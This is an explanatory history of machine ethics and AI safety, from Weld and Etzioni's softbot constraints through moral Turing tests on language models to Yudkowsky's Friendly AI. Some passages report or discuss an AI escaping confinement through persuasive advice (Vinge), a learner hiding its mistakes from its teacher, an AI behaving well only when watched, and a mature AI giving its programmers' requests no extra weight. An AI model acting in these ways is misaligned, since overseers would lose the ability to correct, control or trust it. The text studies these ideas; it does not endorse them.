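Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to formalise the First Law, and they ended with a long list of questions. One was whether an agent could make trade-offs without the heavy computation they had tried to avoid. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, and the agent must decide how many. They considered a constraint to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but the agent might have to compare every plan to satisfy it.

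Weld and Etzioni did not settle who should write the constraints. A user can protect his own documents if he knows what a softbot might do to them, but a beginner probably doesn't. On a shared computer, one person's dont-disturb constraint could prevent another from deleting his own files. The constraints would be logically consistent, since doing nothing would satisfy them all, but the users would still disagree about what the softbot should do.

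Uncertainty is hard to add to these constraints. If the archive command fails once in a thousand times without warning, the softbot can never guarantee that deleting the original is safe, so a strict reading of dont-disturb would forbid the deletion. A designer who wanted to permit it would have to choose an acceptable risk, presumably a smaller one for a doctoral thesis than for a shopping list. The agent would then need some of the numerical judgements that the constraints were meant to replace. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, regard incomplete models as inevitable for systems that operate in the open world.

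The formal definition also assumes that only the agent causes change. If a colleague deletes paper.tex while the softbot is working, the constraint is broken even though the softbot did nothing wrong. The definition also does not protect a new document that the user saves after the softbot starts, because it covers only documents that existed at the start. Weld and Etzioni's informal version, in which none of the agent's own actions may make the condition false, handles the colleague's deletion better but requires more than a simple comparison between two states.

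The First Law also forbids harm by inaction. Weld and Etzioni called an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself. They noted that a prompt to confirm the deletion of all one's files is already a primitive form of vigilance. They suggested adding a name to each constraint, so that an agent could guard against violations by itself, a particular person or everyone.

Weld and Etzioni saw several problems with this. An agent that does not know what Sam is trying to do may undo his work or tidy his desk before he has finished. They suspected that users would find vigilance "extremely annoying". The agent might also refuse useful work because it was spending all its time looking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

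*AutoRT* (2024) describes a system that uses AI models to direct many robots. Its rules forbid a robot to injure a human but omit the law's phrase "through inaction". The designers explained that their robots had limited agency and that they did not want to bias them towards inaction. They also put self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to ask for tasks that endangered the robots than the other way round. Other rules ban tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment. These bans are closer to Weld and Etzioni's narrow conditions than to a general duty to avoid harm.

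### Later research on side effects

The call to arms received at least one direct answer, Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (2001), a contribution to a Seattle workshop. In 2009, an anthology on safety in multi-agent systems reprinted *The First Law of Robotics*.

The problem became much better known through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which calls it "avoiding negative side effects". Its standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way and nobody has told it to avoid breaking things. *Concrete Problems* cites Weld and Etzioni's paper, but none of the five approaches to side effects it describes uses dont-disturb or restore.

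Amodei and colleagues mainly considered agents that learn from numerical rewards. They noted that a designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but there may be too many kinds of "vase" to list. Weld and Etzioni's constraints save the user from repeating the list with every order, but somebody still has to write it. Amodei and colleagues hoped to find a general measure of disturbance that would make the list unnecessary.

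A simple version penalises the agent for how far the world has moved from its initial state. As Amodei and colleagues noted, this agent would also resist changes that others made. Weld and Etzioni's formal definition has the same weakness once others can act. Another version compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing can also be harmful, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops and may drop it.

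Some researchers have instead tried to preserve what an agent could do later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, so a robot that might later have to move the vase has a reason not to break it. But the robot's own abilities are an unreliable guide to other people's interests. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where it can still reach it but shorter agents cannot.

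Klassen and colleagues brought the problem back to classical planning, where they thought incomplete goals had been overlooked. Weld and Etzioni had raised roughly this problem at the same conference 28 years earlier, but Klassen and colleagues do not discuss them in their review of related work. In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. The oil blocks a beaver and a raccoon from three goals, such as reaching a tree or a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

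An ordinary plan changed 17 facts besides the goal and blocked all three animal goals. A plan that minimised such changes reduced the number to 13 but still blocked all three. When the planner minimised blocked goals instead, it blocked only one, but planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second. Weld and Etzioni's restore procedure would try to clean the squares one by one and drop whatever it could not achieve, regardless of which squares the animals needed. Klassen and colleagues' planner chose better because it was given the animals' goals, which it might have to guess in a real environment.

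Other planning researchers have returned to explicit prohibitions. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) developed ways to find plans in which a dangerous condition is never true. This is stricter than dont-disturb, which allows violations that existed before the agent started.

Developers who build on language models can state the rules in ordinary English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's laws, with and without the Zeroth Law, among its handwritten rules for robots. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) gives a language model all four laws and asks it to analyse whether an answer violates any of them. Another prompt tells the model to write an answer that follows the laws without mentioning them.

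Such a model may rate emptying a file as badly as deleting it, even if no one has written a constraint about empty files. But "harm" is again undefined, and the model's judgement replaces a check that a planner could do exactly. The prompts in *Emergent Alignment* also apply the laws to answers, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner checked actions before the softbot carried them out.

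## The artificial moral agent proposed in 2000

Weld and Etzioni gave a program a few narrow conditions to check. Six years later, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser (2000) asked what a machine would need in order to handle moral considerations in general. They published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* in the Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence. An artificial moral agent is a machine that can take moral considerations into account when it chooses how to act. The title echoes Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*. The article is a preliminary survey of the obstacles to building such a machine and contains no design.

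Allen described the article's origin in a later interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*. A leading figure in AI, whom he doesn't name, had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write something, so he decided to see how far he could take the question. He worked on the philosophy of science and mind, mostly on animal cognition, and had taken postgraduate courses in computer science, but he was not an ethicist. He took his ideas to Varner, an ethicist colleague, who agreed to be a co-author.

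### Useful machines that can do harm

Allen, Varner and Zinser started from the premise that a robot able to do useful things for people without supervision can also harm them. For example, a drug pump that runs at the rate a nurse sets can do little she did not choose. A robot that adjusts the dose while she is with another patient may save lives that the pump would not, but the same freedom lets it give a fatal dose. Like Waldrop's argument, this one does not depend on machines being more intelligent than people.

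They were concerned about harm to "people and other sentient beings", which goes further than Asimov's laws. A robot built to their standard would have a reason to refuse an order to starve a dog. They also wanted the machine itself to be able to assess how its actions affect others. A thermostat may suit its owner perfectly but cannot assess its effects on anyone, and a powerful machine with the same limitation would serve only the people who deployed it. They wrote that building machines that can make this assessment and act on it may turn out to be "the most important task" for designers of intelligent automata. The philosopher Peter Danielson quotes this passage in his encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality*.

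In the interview, Allen used a distinction from *Moral Machines*, his later book with Wallach, to explain when designers can make all of a machine's moral decisions in advance. A machine has operational morality if its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and chosen what it should do in each. This is feasible when the machine has few options and operates in a closed environment, as a lift does. In a more open environment, the machine itself has to detect which features of a situation matter morally and choose accordingly. Allen and Wallach called this functional morality, partly to acknowledge that such a machine might still fall short of full human moral agency.

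One obstacle is that ethicists disagree about the standard the machine should meet, not just about particular cases. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill held that saving a drowning man is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or in the hope of a reward. Kant gave moral worth only to acts done from duty, so an engineer who follows him has to build the right kind of reasoning into the robot, and perhaps freedom as well. The commentary *Coleman's Kantian Computers* describes one attempt. Kant reconciled freedom with determinism by placing them in separate realms, and Coleman compared these realms to a computer's software and hardware. The comparison is only suggestive, because the hardware determines what the software does next, and many people would say that freedom rules this out.

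Allen later played down the disagreement. He said in the interview that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. He and Wallach started from the more modest premise that most machines making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account. An engineer can improve on that without deciding between Kant and Mill. But Allen conceded that people disagree about what counts as harm and when it is acceptable to cause it, and a hospital robot would need guidance on both questions.

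### What a moral theory would have to compute

The other obstacle is computational, and Allen's training helped him with it. He wanted to know whether a computer could carry out the procedures that Bentham's and Kant's theories seem to describe.

Gips's main objection to the utilitarian weighted sum was that well-being is hard to measure. Another difficulty is that an action's effects have effects of their own, and the theory sets no limit on how far ahead to count them. If ten different things might happen at each step after an action, a prediction ten steps ahead has to cover ten billion sequences of events. A computer that examines a million sequences a second would need nearly three hours to do this, and more than eleven days to look two steps further ahead. It would have to repeat the process for every action being compared, and count the effects on every sentient creature. Allen later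 used the term "computational black hole" for rules that require more information than anyone could gather and process.

A designer can limit how far ahead the machine looks, but any limit is a moral choice. A robot that looked only one day ahead would give a patient a painkiller even if it would ruin his liver over a year. Letting the machine set its own limit does not remove the problem, because the patient would have to wait while it worked out how much good further calculation would do. A machine could use rules of thumb, as people do, but somebody would have to discover which rules usually lead to good results, and the machine would have to recognise the unusual cases in which its rule does not.

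A machine would also have to predict consequences to apply Kant's categorical imperative, which seems to avoid these calculations because it requires only that a person could want everyone to act on the same principle. The machine must identify the purpose of its own action, state the principle behind it, and work out what would happen if all other agents pursued that purpose in the same way. Allen, Varner and Zinser pointed out that this takes a good deal of psychology and a model of a whole population. For example, a software agent that buys concert tickets might reserve ten seats for its user and release nine of them just before the deadline, so that he has a choice. If every agent did this, the hall would appear full within minutes and nobody would have a choice, so the principle fails. To discover this, the agent would have to predict how the other agents and the box office would respond.

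As with Gert's test for exceptions, the result depends on how the agent describes the case. The rule "Reserve ten seats when my user is called Pemberton and it is Tuesday" would harm nobody as a universal law, because hardly anyone would act on it. The test can also rule out harmless actions, such as shopping on Tuesday mornings because the shop is quiet, since the shop would not be quiet if everyone did the same. Philosophers have proposed many ways of excluding such cases, mostly by appealing to a sense of which features of an action are morally relevant. A machine would need that sense before it could use the test.

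### Learned and evolved morality

Children learn morality from examples, praise and punishment, and a machine might learn it the same way. Allen later called this the bottom-up approach, in contrast to the top-down approach of starting from a moral theory. He thought learning systems adapted well to new situations with limited information, but that complex learning systems were hard to explain.

A learner also has to make mistakes to be corrected, and mistakes matter far more in an intensive care unit than in a toy kitchen. The teacher can reward only what he sees, so a machine that hides its mistakes may do as well in training as one that avoids them.

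Evolution can remove the need for a teacher. The main precedent for this approach was Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* (1992), published eight years before his encyclopedia article of the same title. Danielson argued that morality is something people make and that it can be rational to be moral. To support this, he built simple programs, which he called moral robots, and entered them against amoral ones in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

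In that game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows what the other will choose. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

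Robert Axelrod had already organised tournaments, described in a 1984 book, in which programs played the game against one another repeatedly. A program called tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, did well, because a player who gains by cheating in a repeated game loses out later. Danielson took on the harder case of a single round, where nobody can retaliate. He admitted in the encyclopedia article that he was trying to use ethics to solve a problem that is impossible according to game theory. He let the programs communicate and test one another's principles before they chose. This approach built on the work of the philosopher David Gauthier, who had argued that a rational person would become someone who cooperates with others of the same disposition.

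Four kinds of program are enough to show what happens:

- An unconditional cooperator always cooperates.
- A defector never does.
- A conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it.
- A reciprocal cooperator is harder to please. It cooperates only with a program whose cooperation depends on its own, so it takes advantage of one that would have cooperated anyway.

The following tournament is invented. Each program plays one round against each of the four kinds, including a copy of itself.

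| Program | Against unconditional | Against defector | Against conditional | Against reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Both of the discriminating programs beat the defector, as Danielson's argument requires. But the saint comes last, and the winner leads because it cheats the saint. If programs multiplied according to their scores, the unconditional cooperators would tend to die out. The conditional and reciprocal cooperators would then score the same, and nobody could tell from their conduct which was the opportunist. Danielson reports in his encyclopedia article that research of this kind commonly gives reciprocity and fairness a larger role and altruism a smaller one. Selection favors whatever scores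 well in the game, so a designer who relies on it will get a kind machine only if kindness scores well.

The programs' task was also too limited for Allen, Varner and Zinser's purposes, because they only chose between two options, with the value of each outcome fixed in a table. A real robot would have to find its own options and work out whom they affect. The game also doesn't represent bystanders, so two companies that agree to keep their prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, at their customers' expense. Danielson acknowledged that a simulation's assumptions can be hard for critics to find, and that no existing system of cooperating programs was sophisticated enough to understand harm to humans.

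Researchers still train agents on such games. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) describes agents that learn from experience in social dilemmas, with moral considerations built into their rewards. It places methods on a scale from fully hard-coded to entirely learned, finds most of the popular ones at the two ends, and recommends mixtures. Allen also came to favour a mixture. In the interview he imagined a machine with trained reactions that are sound in most circumstances. The machine would later review the results against its principles, then retrain the reactions or revise the principles. He admitted that this was a very hard problem, and perhaps where the project slides into science fiction.

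### The moral Turing test

If nobody can agree on a moral theory, it would help to be able to recognise a moral machine without one. Alan Turing had proposed something similar for intelligence in 1950. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered several ways of adapting this test to morality.

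| Version | What the judge sees | The machine passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Answers from a human and a machine to questions about morality | The judge cannot pick out the machine more often than chance allows |
| Conduct | Pairs of descriptions of things a human and a machine have actually done, with all clues to identity removed | The judge cannot pick out the machine more often than chance allows |
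| Comparison | The same pairs of descriptions | The judge does not rate the machine as less moral than the human |

The conversational version tests whether a machine can give reasons. A Kantian might accept that, since for Kant a good agent has to reason in a certain way. Mill would not. It also conflicts with common sense, because many people think small children, or even dogs, can behave well or badly without being able to explain themselves. An articulate machine may also be a bad one, just as a confidence trickster can discuss honesty fluently. Good's machine, for example, might have worked out what an ethical system requires without any inclination to comply.

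*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) notes critics' complaint that Turing's original format requires the machine to deceive while the human need only be honest. This flaw is minor in a test of intelligence but more serious when the format is used to test morality, because a machine that answered truthfully when the judge asked about its childhood would give itself away.

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that a machine could fail the version of the moral Turing test based on conduct by behaving better than a human. If the machine always returned a lost wallet and the human did so only half the time, the judge would soon be able to tell them apart. They therefore proposed the comparative moral Turing test, which a machine can pass even if the judge can tell it from the human.

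The result depends heavily on the human in the comparison, since behaving better than a swindler shows little about a machine's morality. It also depends on the judge. A judge in a slave-owning town in 1850 might well have failed a machine that hid a runaway slave. The test measures whether some judge considers a machine at least as good as some person, so it leaves the dispute about moral standards unresolved.

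The comparison also leaves open how to combine the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge compares ten pairs of actions and prefers the machine's in nine, but in the tenth the human told a small lie and the machine let someone die. If the verdicts are simply counted, the machine easily passes. One remedy is to require that the machine do no worse than the human in any pair. This is much stricter, but the machine would still only need to match whatever the human happened to do.

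Matching human conduct may not be enough. People lie, lose their tempers and neglect their duties, and Allen, Varner and Zinser thought that this might be unacceptable in a machine. We forgive a tired nurse who snaps at a patient more readily than we would forgive a manufacturer who sold a robot that did it. Yet they also thought that moral perfection might be beyond any computer, for the reasons that make the utilitarian and Kantian procedures so demanding. The right standard presumably lies somewhere in between and varies with the job. A robot that gives out medicines and makes half as many mistakes as a pharmacist would be an improvement, even though it would still occasionally poison a patient. It is harder to say how much better a robot would be if it betrayed people's trust half as often as a human does.

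### Running the test on language models

Nobody seems to have run the test systematically for more than twenty years. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues believed they were the first to do so, in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, and ten short scenarios of people behaving badly. Five involved real wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog. The other five involved only breaches of social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

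The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Trained raters chose the best answer to each scenario. GPT-4 received the same question with a limit of 600 characters, and the researchers always kept its first answer. They did not ask it to pretend to be human. 286 American adults then compared the answers in pairs on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. Only seven guessed that a machine had written some.

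For each quality, a participant who preferred the computer's answer in all ten pairs scored −10, and one who always preferred the student's scored +10. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and for agreement with the answer, and −1 for fairness, virtue, trustworthiness and being the better person. The participants saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Across all ten qualities the median was −1.4. The preference for the computer was consistent across participants but not strong. For example, a participant with no ties who scored −2 chose the computer six times and the student four.

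The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four out of five participants were right more than half the time. Correct judgements ranged from 58% for a scenario about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 thus passed a version of the comparative test but failed the test in which participants had to tell human from machine, the combination that Allen, Varner and Zinser had worried about. Aharoni and colleagues suggested that participants may have recognised the computer's answers by their quality. But participants most often mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters against the students' 324, so these differences may be a simpler explanation.

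The result is weaker evidence of moral ability than it sounds. Beginners in philosophy wrote the human answers, though the researchers had picked their best work. Almost everyone can see without help that armed robbery is wrong, so the participants were mostly judging how well each answer explained a verdict they already held. The scenarios were also written for the respondents, with the morally relevant facts plainly stated.

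In *Discerning What Matters*, Snoswell and Lazar (2025) compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on the usual short ethical vignettes. A second experiment used new scenarios that buried the morally relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than humans at picking those features out. Allen's functional morality requires this ability, and applying the categorical imperative presupposes it. The models in both studies are no longer the newest, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about what current systems can do. A test with tidy scenarios can overestimate a machine because the relevant features have already been picked out, which is the hardest part of the task.

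Neither experiment looked at what a machine does. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test is about attributing morality to actions, which someone can do well without ever helping anybody. They cite a similar objection by Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who wanted to judge machines by morally significant actions in actual situations. The objection applies to the conversational version and to Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, but it applies less well to the other versions in the 2000 article, which use descriptions of the machine's real actions. Somebody has to observe those actions and describe them accurately, but courts also rely on testimony. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot discussed his argument in 2024, and Bohn published a reply in 2025.

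### Who answers for the machine

People also worry about the phrase "moral agent" because we usually hold moral agents responsible for what they do. Calling a machine one may therefore seem to excuse its makers and owners from responsibility.

Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime of the University of Edinburgh had already supplied the grounds for this objection in *Just Another Artifact* (1998). They were responding to computer scientists who predicted that intelligent machines would take over the world, and one of their examples was a lecture on the singularity that Vinge gave at MIT in 1994. Bryson and Kime replied that AI programs are artefacts that people design and control. They argued that the real danger, as with factories, weapons and advertising, is that the people in control will be careless or malicious. "There is no Singularity", they wrote, because the change was gradual and already under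 way.

Bryson and Kime explained the fears psychologically. People feel obligations mainly towards those they identify with, such as their families and neighbours. Because people like to distinguish themselves from animals, they have come to treat language, mathematics and reason as the essence of being human. A machine that displays any of these seems human, so people credit it with the rest of human nature, including the desire for power. But a chess computer that can defeat most people has no representation of power or society, and nobody thinks a calculator wants anything. Bryson and Kime saw two dangers in identifying too closely with machines. People might mistake machines for members of society and so misjudge what the machines can do, and might give them too much weight when balancing obligations.

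Bryson and Kime's best example is the internet worm of the 1980s. Its programmer wanted to put copies on as many computers as possible. Because of a mistake in the code, the worm kept copying itself on each machine until the machine could do nothing else, and it disabled computers around the world. Bryson and Kime wrote that it no more intended this than a bomb intends to destroy a city. The responsibility was plainly the programmer's. The worm is an equally good example for Allen, Varner and Zinser, who worried about machines doing harm in ignorance. A program that could detect that it was overloading its host might have stopped. One can want such a program and still blame its programmer when it fails, much as a car maker remains liable for automatic brakes.

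The two sides differ more over supervision. Bryson and Kime wanted people to audit unpredictable programs regularly, perhaps with help from other programs of a quite different design. They offered credit card companies as a model of responsible use. A learning program flags purchases that don't fit a customer's habits, and a human officer then telephones the customer, so nobody is jailed on the program's judgment alone. When Allen gave his interview, around ten years later, his examples of machines choosing among options with moral consequences "without direct human oversight" included the approval of credit card transactions, the allocation of hospital resources and automatic sentries on national borders. If an officer really does check each case, the program doesn't need to know anything about ethics. Allen's argument for giving it some moral sensitivity becomes much stronger once the checking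 stops, or the officer approves whatever the program suggests, because the program then decides what happens to people.

Allen took the objection about responsibility seriously. His list of publications includes a 2011 chapter with Wallach titled "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?" In the interview he defended the term "artificial moral agent". He said that artificial sweeteners are not sugar, and that the word "artificial" reminds us of our own part in shaping these systems. He thought that putting it next to "moral agent" might create a dissonance that would make users wary of overestimating the machines.

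That is a guess about psychology, and it could easily be wrong. The term "artificial intelligence" contains the same warning, yet Bryson and Kime observed in 1998 that the public credited machines with far more intelligence than they had. Aharoni and colleagues' study gives Allen a little support. Participants preferred the computer's moral answers when they did not know the source, but still described themselves as fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. However, they had heard the source described as a computer chatbot, not as a moral agent.

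Both sides could agree to separate a machine's duties from its claims on us. Sparrow proposes a test for those claims in *The Turing triage test*. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces a dilemma. If replacing one patient with a machine leaves the doctor with the same kind of dilemma, the machine has moral standing comparable to a person's. An artificial moral agent could choose well in every case and still fail this test. Bryson and Kime had suggested a reason it usually would fail: people can back up a program but can't replace a patient.

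## How Friendly AI arose, 1993 to 2001

Bryson and Kime had Vernor Vinge, among others, in mind when they denied that there was a singularity. Vinge, a science fiction writer in the mathematics department at San Diego State University, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* ran a slightly changed version that winter. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

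### Vinge on confinement and rules

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over from humans in driving progress and our models of the future stop working. He thought such intelligence might arise from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He thought Good had described the intelligence explosion correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

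K. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery), had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them, but Vinge thought neither method would work.

Vinge argued against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about a year to plan for every half-minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of subjective time, the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The argument works even if the machine is fast but not brilliant. It assumes that the masters act on advice they cannot fully check. They could ask only for things that are easy to verify, such as proofs of theorems, but then they would lose most of the benefit of having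 the machine.

Vinge objected to rules such as Asimov's because he thought that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. A year later, Weld and Etzioni expected almost the opposite, writing that society would reject agents that nobody could make safe. Both could be right about different buyers. Someone whose softbot deletes his thesis will want a safer one, but an army may prefer the more dangerous machine because its enemies will suffer most of the damage.

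Vinge also thought that laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first, so he could only hope that people could influence the initial conditions. He considered enhancing human intelligence instead of building AI, but could not say that this was safer, because humans have evolved to compete in deadly ways. He thought a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon", but did not say how to build a benign one. The closest he came to an ethical principle was a "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. He remembered the rule from Good but said he could not find the source.

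### From reaching the Singularity to making it safe

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" followed in 1998, and a mailing list for singularitarians started in March 1999. On 1 January 2000, he published "The Singularitarian Principles" and *The Plan to Singularity*.

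In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky set out to explain how people could reach the Singularity and proposed an institution for doing so. Timelines Wiki dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. Before that, he had less reason to worry about building one quickly, because if superintelligence brings good values with it, it makes sense to build it as soon as possible.

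Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The institute later named the same three founders and the same year, and a note added to the *Plan* confirms the month. According to the note, much of the *Plan* was obsolete because Yudkowsky had come to think a small private team might be able to build the AI without first creating a whole industry.

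The institute's first stated purpose, as given on its Form 990, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file this annual tax return after the year it covers, so the wording is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was already using "Friendly" as a technical term when the institute began in July 2000.

*"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives better evidence. Yudkowsky sent this message on 18 April 2001 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. He reminded them that "back in September" he had said he was taking time off from "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write a small subpaper called "Friendly AI". The subpaper was now more than twice as long as the rest of the work. This takes the term back to September 2000. The date depends on Yudkowsky's memory, but he was writing to people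 who could have corrected him.

According to the version history in *Creating Friendly AI*, an unfinished section called "Friendly AI" was online by 16 January 2001, though the institute's main site did not link to it. The April message announced version 0.9, and in May Yudkowsky separated the text from "Coding a Transhuman AI". Version 1.0 came out on 15 June with a set of guidelines, though Timelines Wiki dates the guidelines to 14 June.

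In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive quickly and be safe. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler chaired, he wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term aim was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first AI to surpass humans. He also wrote that it was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other projects. LittleSis, a public database of people and organisations, describes the Singularity Institute as founded to accelerate AI and focused on its risks only since 2005, which makes the change sound too sudden.

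Yudkowsky argued for combining the two. He reasoned that more powerful computers make AI easier to build, until any good hacker can do it, but do not make it easier to invent a theory of friendliness. The longer people wait, the more likely it becomes that someone who could never have solved the harder problem of friendliness will build an AI. He concluded that a Friendly AI should come soon after AI becomes feasible, and preferably before advanced nanotechnology.

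The argument leaves out what researchers could do with the extra time. Ten more years of work might help them understand friendliness, even if faster chips do not. Yudkowsky also thought delay was not a realistic option. He did not believe all countries would give up AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in 2000, and he expected regulators to demand something unworkable, such as "nonoverridable Asimov Laws".

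### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky took up the problem because he foresaw a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and improve its own code. He asked designers to allow for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, after which the AI might develop its own nanotechnology and have almost unlimited physical power. He thought such a rapid rise was both the most likely outcome and the most dangerous. His prediction, like Good's argument, is open to the doubt that improvements may become harder to find.

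He defended planning for this case by comparing it to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many will cross, most of them in heavy trucks. Similarly, forecasters can be cautious by predicting slow progress, but designers have to assume fast progress.

Yudkowsky also considered the stakes. An AI that controls a city's traffic can endanger a few million people, whereas a superintelligent one could affect billions. On a strict count of lives, a 0.1% chance of the superintelligent AI would deserve as much attention as a 100% chance of the traffic-control AI. Yudkowsky said he was not strictly that kind of utilitarian, but he thought the point was valid.

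These assumptions ruled out many safeguards. Designers could not rely on the AI being too stupid to escape, or on feeding it false beliefs, because it would outgrow both. They also could not count on being able to switch off the first version if it went wrong. That version could contain mistakes as long as they left it able to correct itself.

### Goals that may be mistaken

Yudkowsky distinguished what a Friendly AI should do, how it could learn this, and why it would want to learn. He called the last problem friendship structure and thought it was the one unique to Friendly AI. Good had left this problem open in "Ethical Machines".

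Yudkowsky's provisional account of what the AI should do centred on what people want for themselves. The AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and it should try to fulfil people's requests. He expected this account to need correction, and he updated it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Most of the 2001 text is about how an AI could recover if its programmers had given it the wrong account.

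Yudkowsky began with an ordinary system of goals, in which an AI pursues supergoals for their own sake and subgoals only because it predicts that they will lead to a supergoal. If the prediction fails, the subgoal loses its value. For example, a builder who needs one more block for the top of a tower should not take it from the bottom, because he wants the block only to build the tower. Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed AI would avoid such mistakes by judging each action by its effect on the supergoals.

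This does not help if the supergoal itself is wrong. Carbonell's POLITICS had treated whatever goals it received as final. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its supergoals as uncertain descriptions of something outside itself, much as an astronomer treats a calculated orbit as an estimate of a planet's actual path. The AI could then use what the programmers say about friendliness as evidence to improve the description. He called this "external reference semantics".

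The AI would weigh the evidence using Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities. The following case and its figures are invented. Suppose that an AI in a hospital considers two accounts of its purpose. It gives a probability of 0.8 to "relieve pain" and 0.2 to "relieve pain only if the patient agrees". It sedates a patient who had refused the drug, and a programmer tells it that this was wrong. The AI estimates that the programmer would object with probability 0.9 if the second account were correct, and 0.1 if the first were. The new probability of the second account is

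(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The AI now considers the second account more likely and will ask patients before it sedates them. If it had been certain that its purpose was to relieve pain, it would not have treated the same objection as evidence about what it ought to do, and might only have learned to give the sedative when the programmer was out of the room.

Yudkowsky's "anchors" let programmers mark an action as bad without fully explaining, or even knowing, why they object to it. If the reason they give turns out to be a fallacy, the AI looks for the real reason instead of simply dropping the objection. Another part of the design, "causal validity semantics", has the AI think of itself as the product of a process in which some influences were more legitimate than others. For example, it could treat a programmer's considered judgement as a valid influence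 on its goals and a typing error as an invalid one.

This depends on the AI starting with roughly the right idea of what counts as evidence and as a legitimate influence. If it thought the programmer was equally likely to object under either account, the probabilities would stay at 0.8 and 0.2 no matter how often he objected. Yudkowsky hoped the AI could also correct faults in its methods, but it would have to use some of those methods to do so. He acknowledged that an AI without strong initial ideas about what to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

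Yudkowsky wanted an AI that was open to correction but not obedient. Once mature, it would give the programmers' requests and statements no more weight than anyone else's. His model was Martin Luther King rather than a servant. Gips had not explained who would correct such a machine if its ethics were mistaken. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would correct itself, but this is reassuring only if its method of correction works.

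### Staying friendly while changing itself

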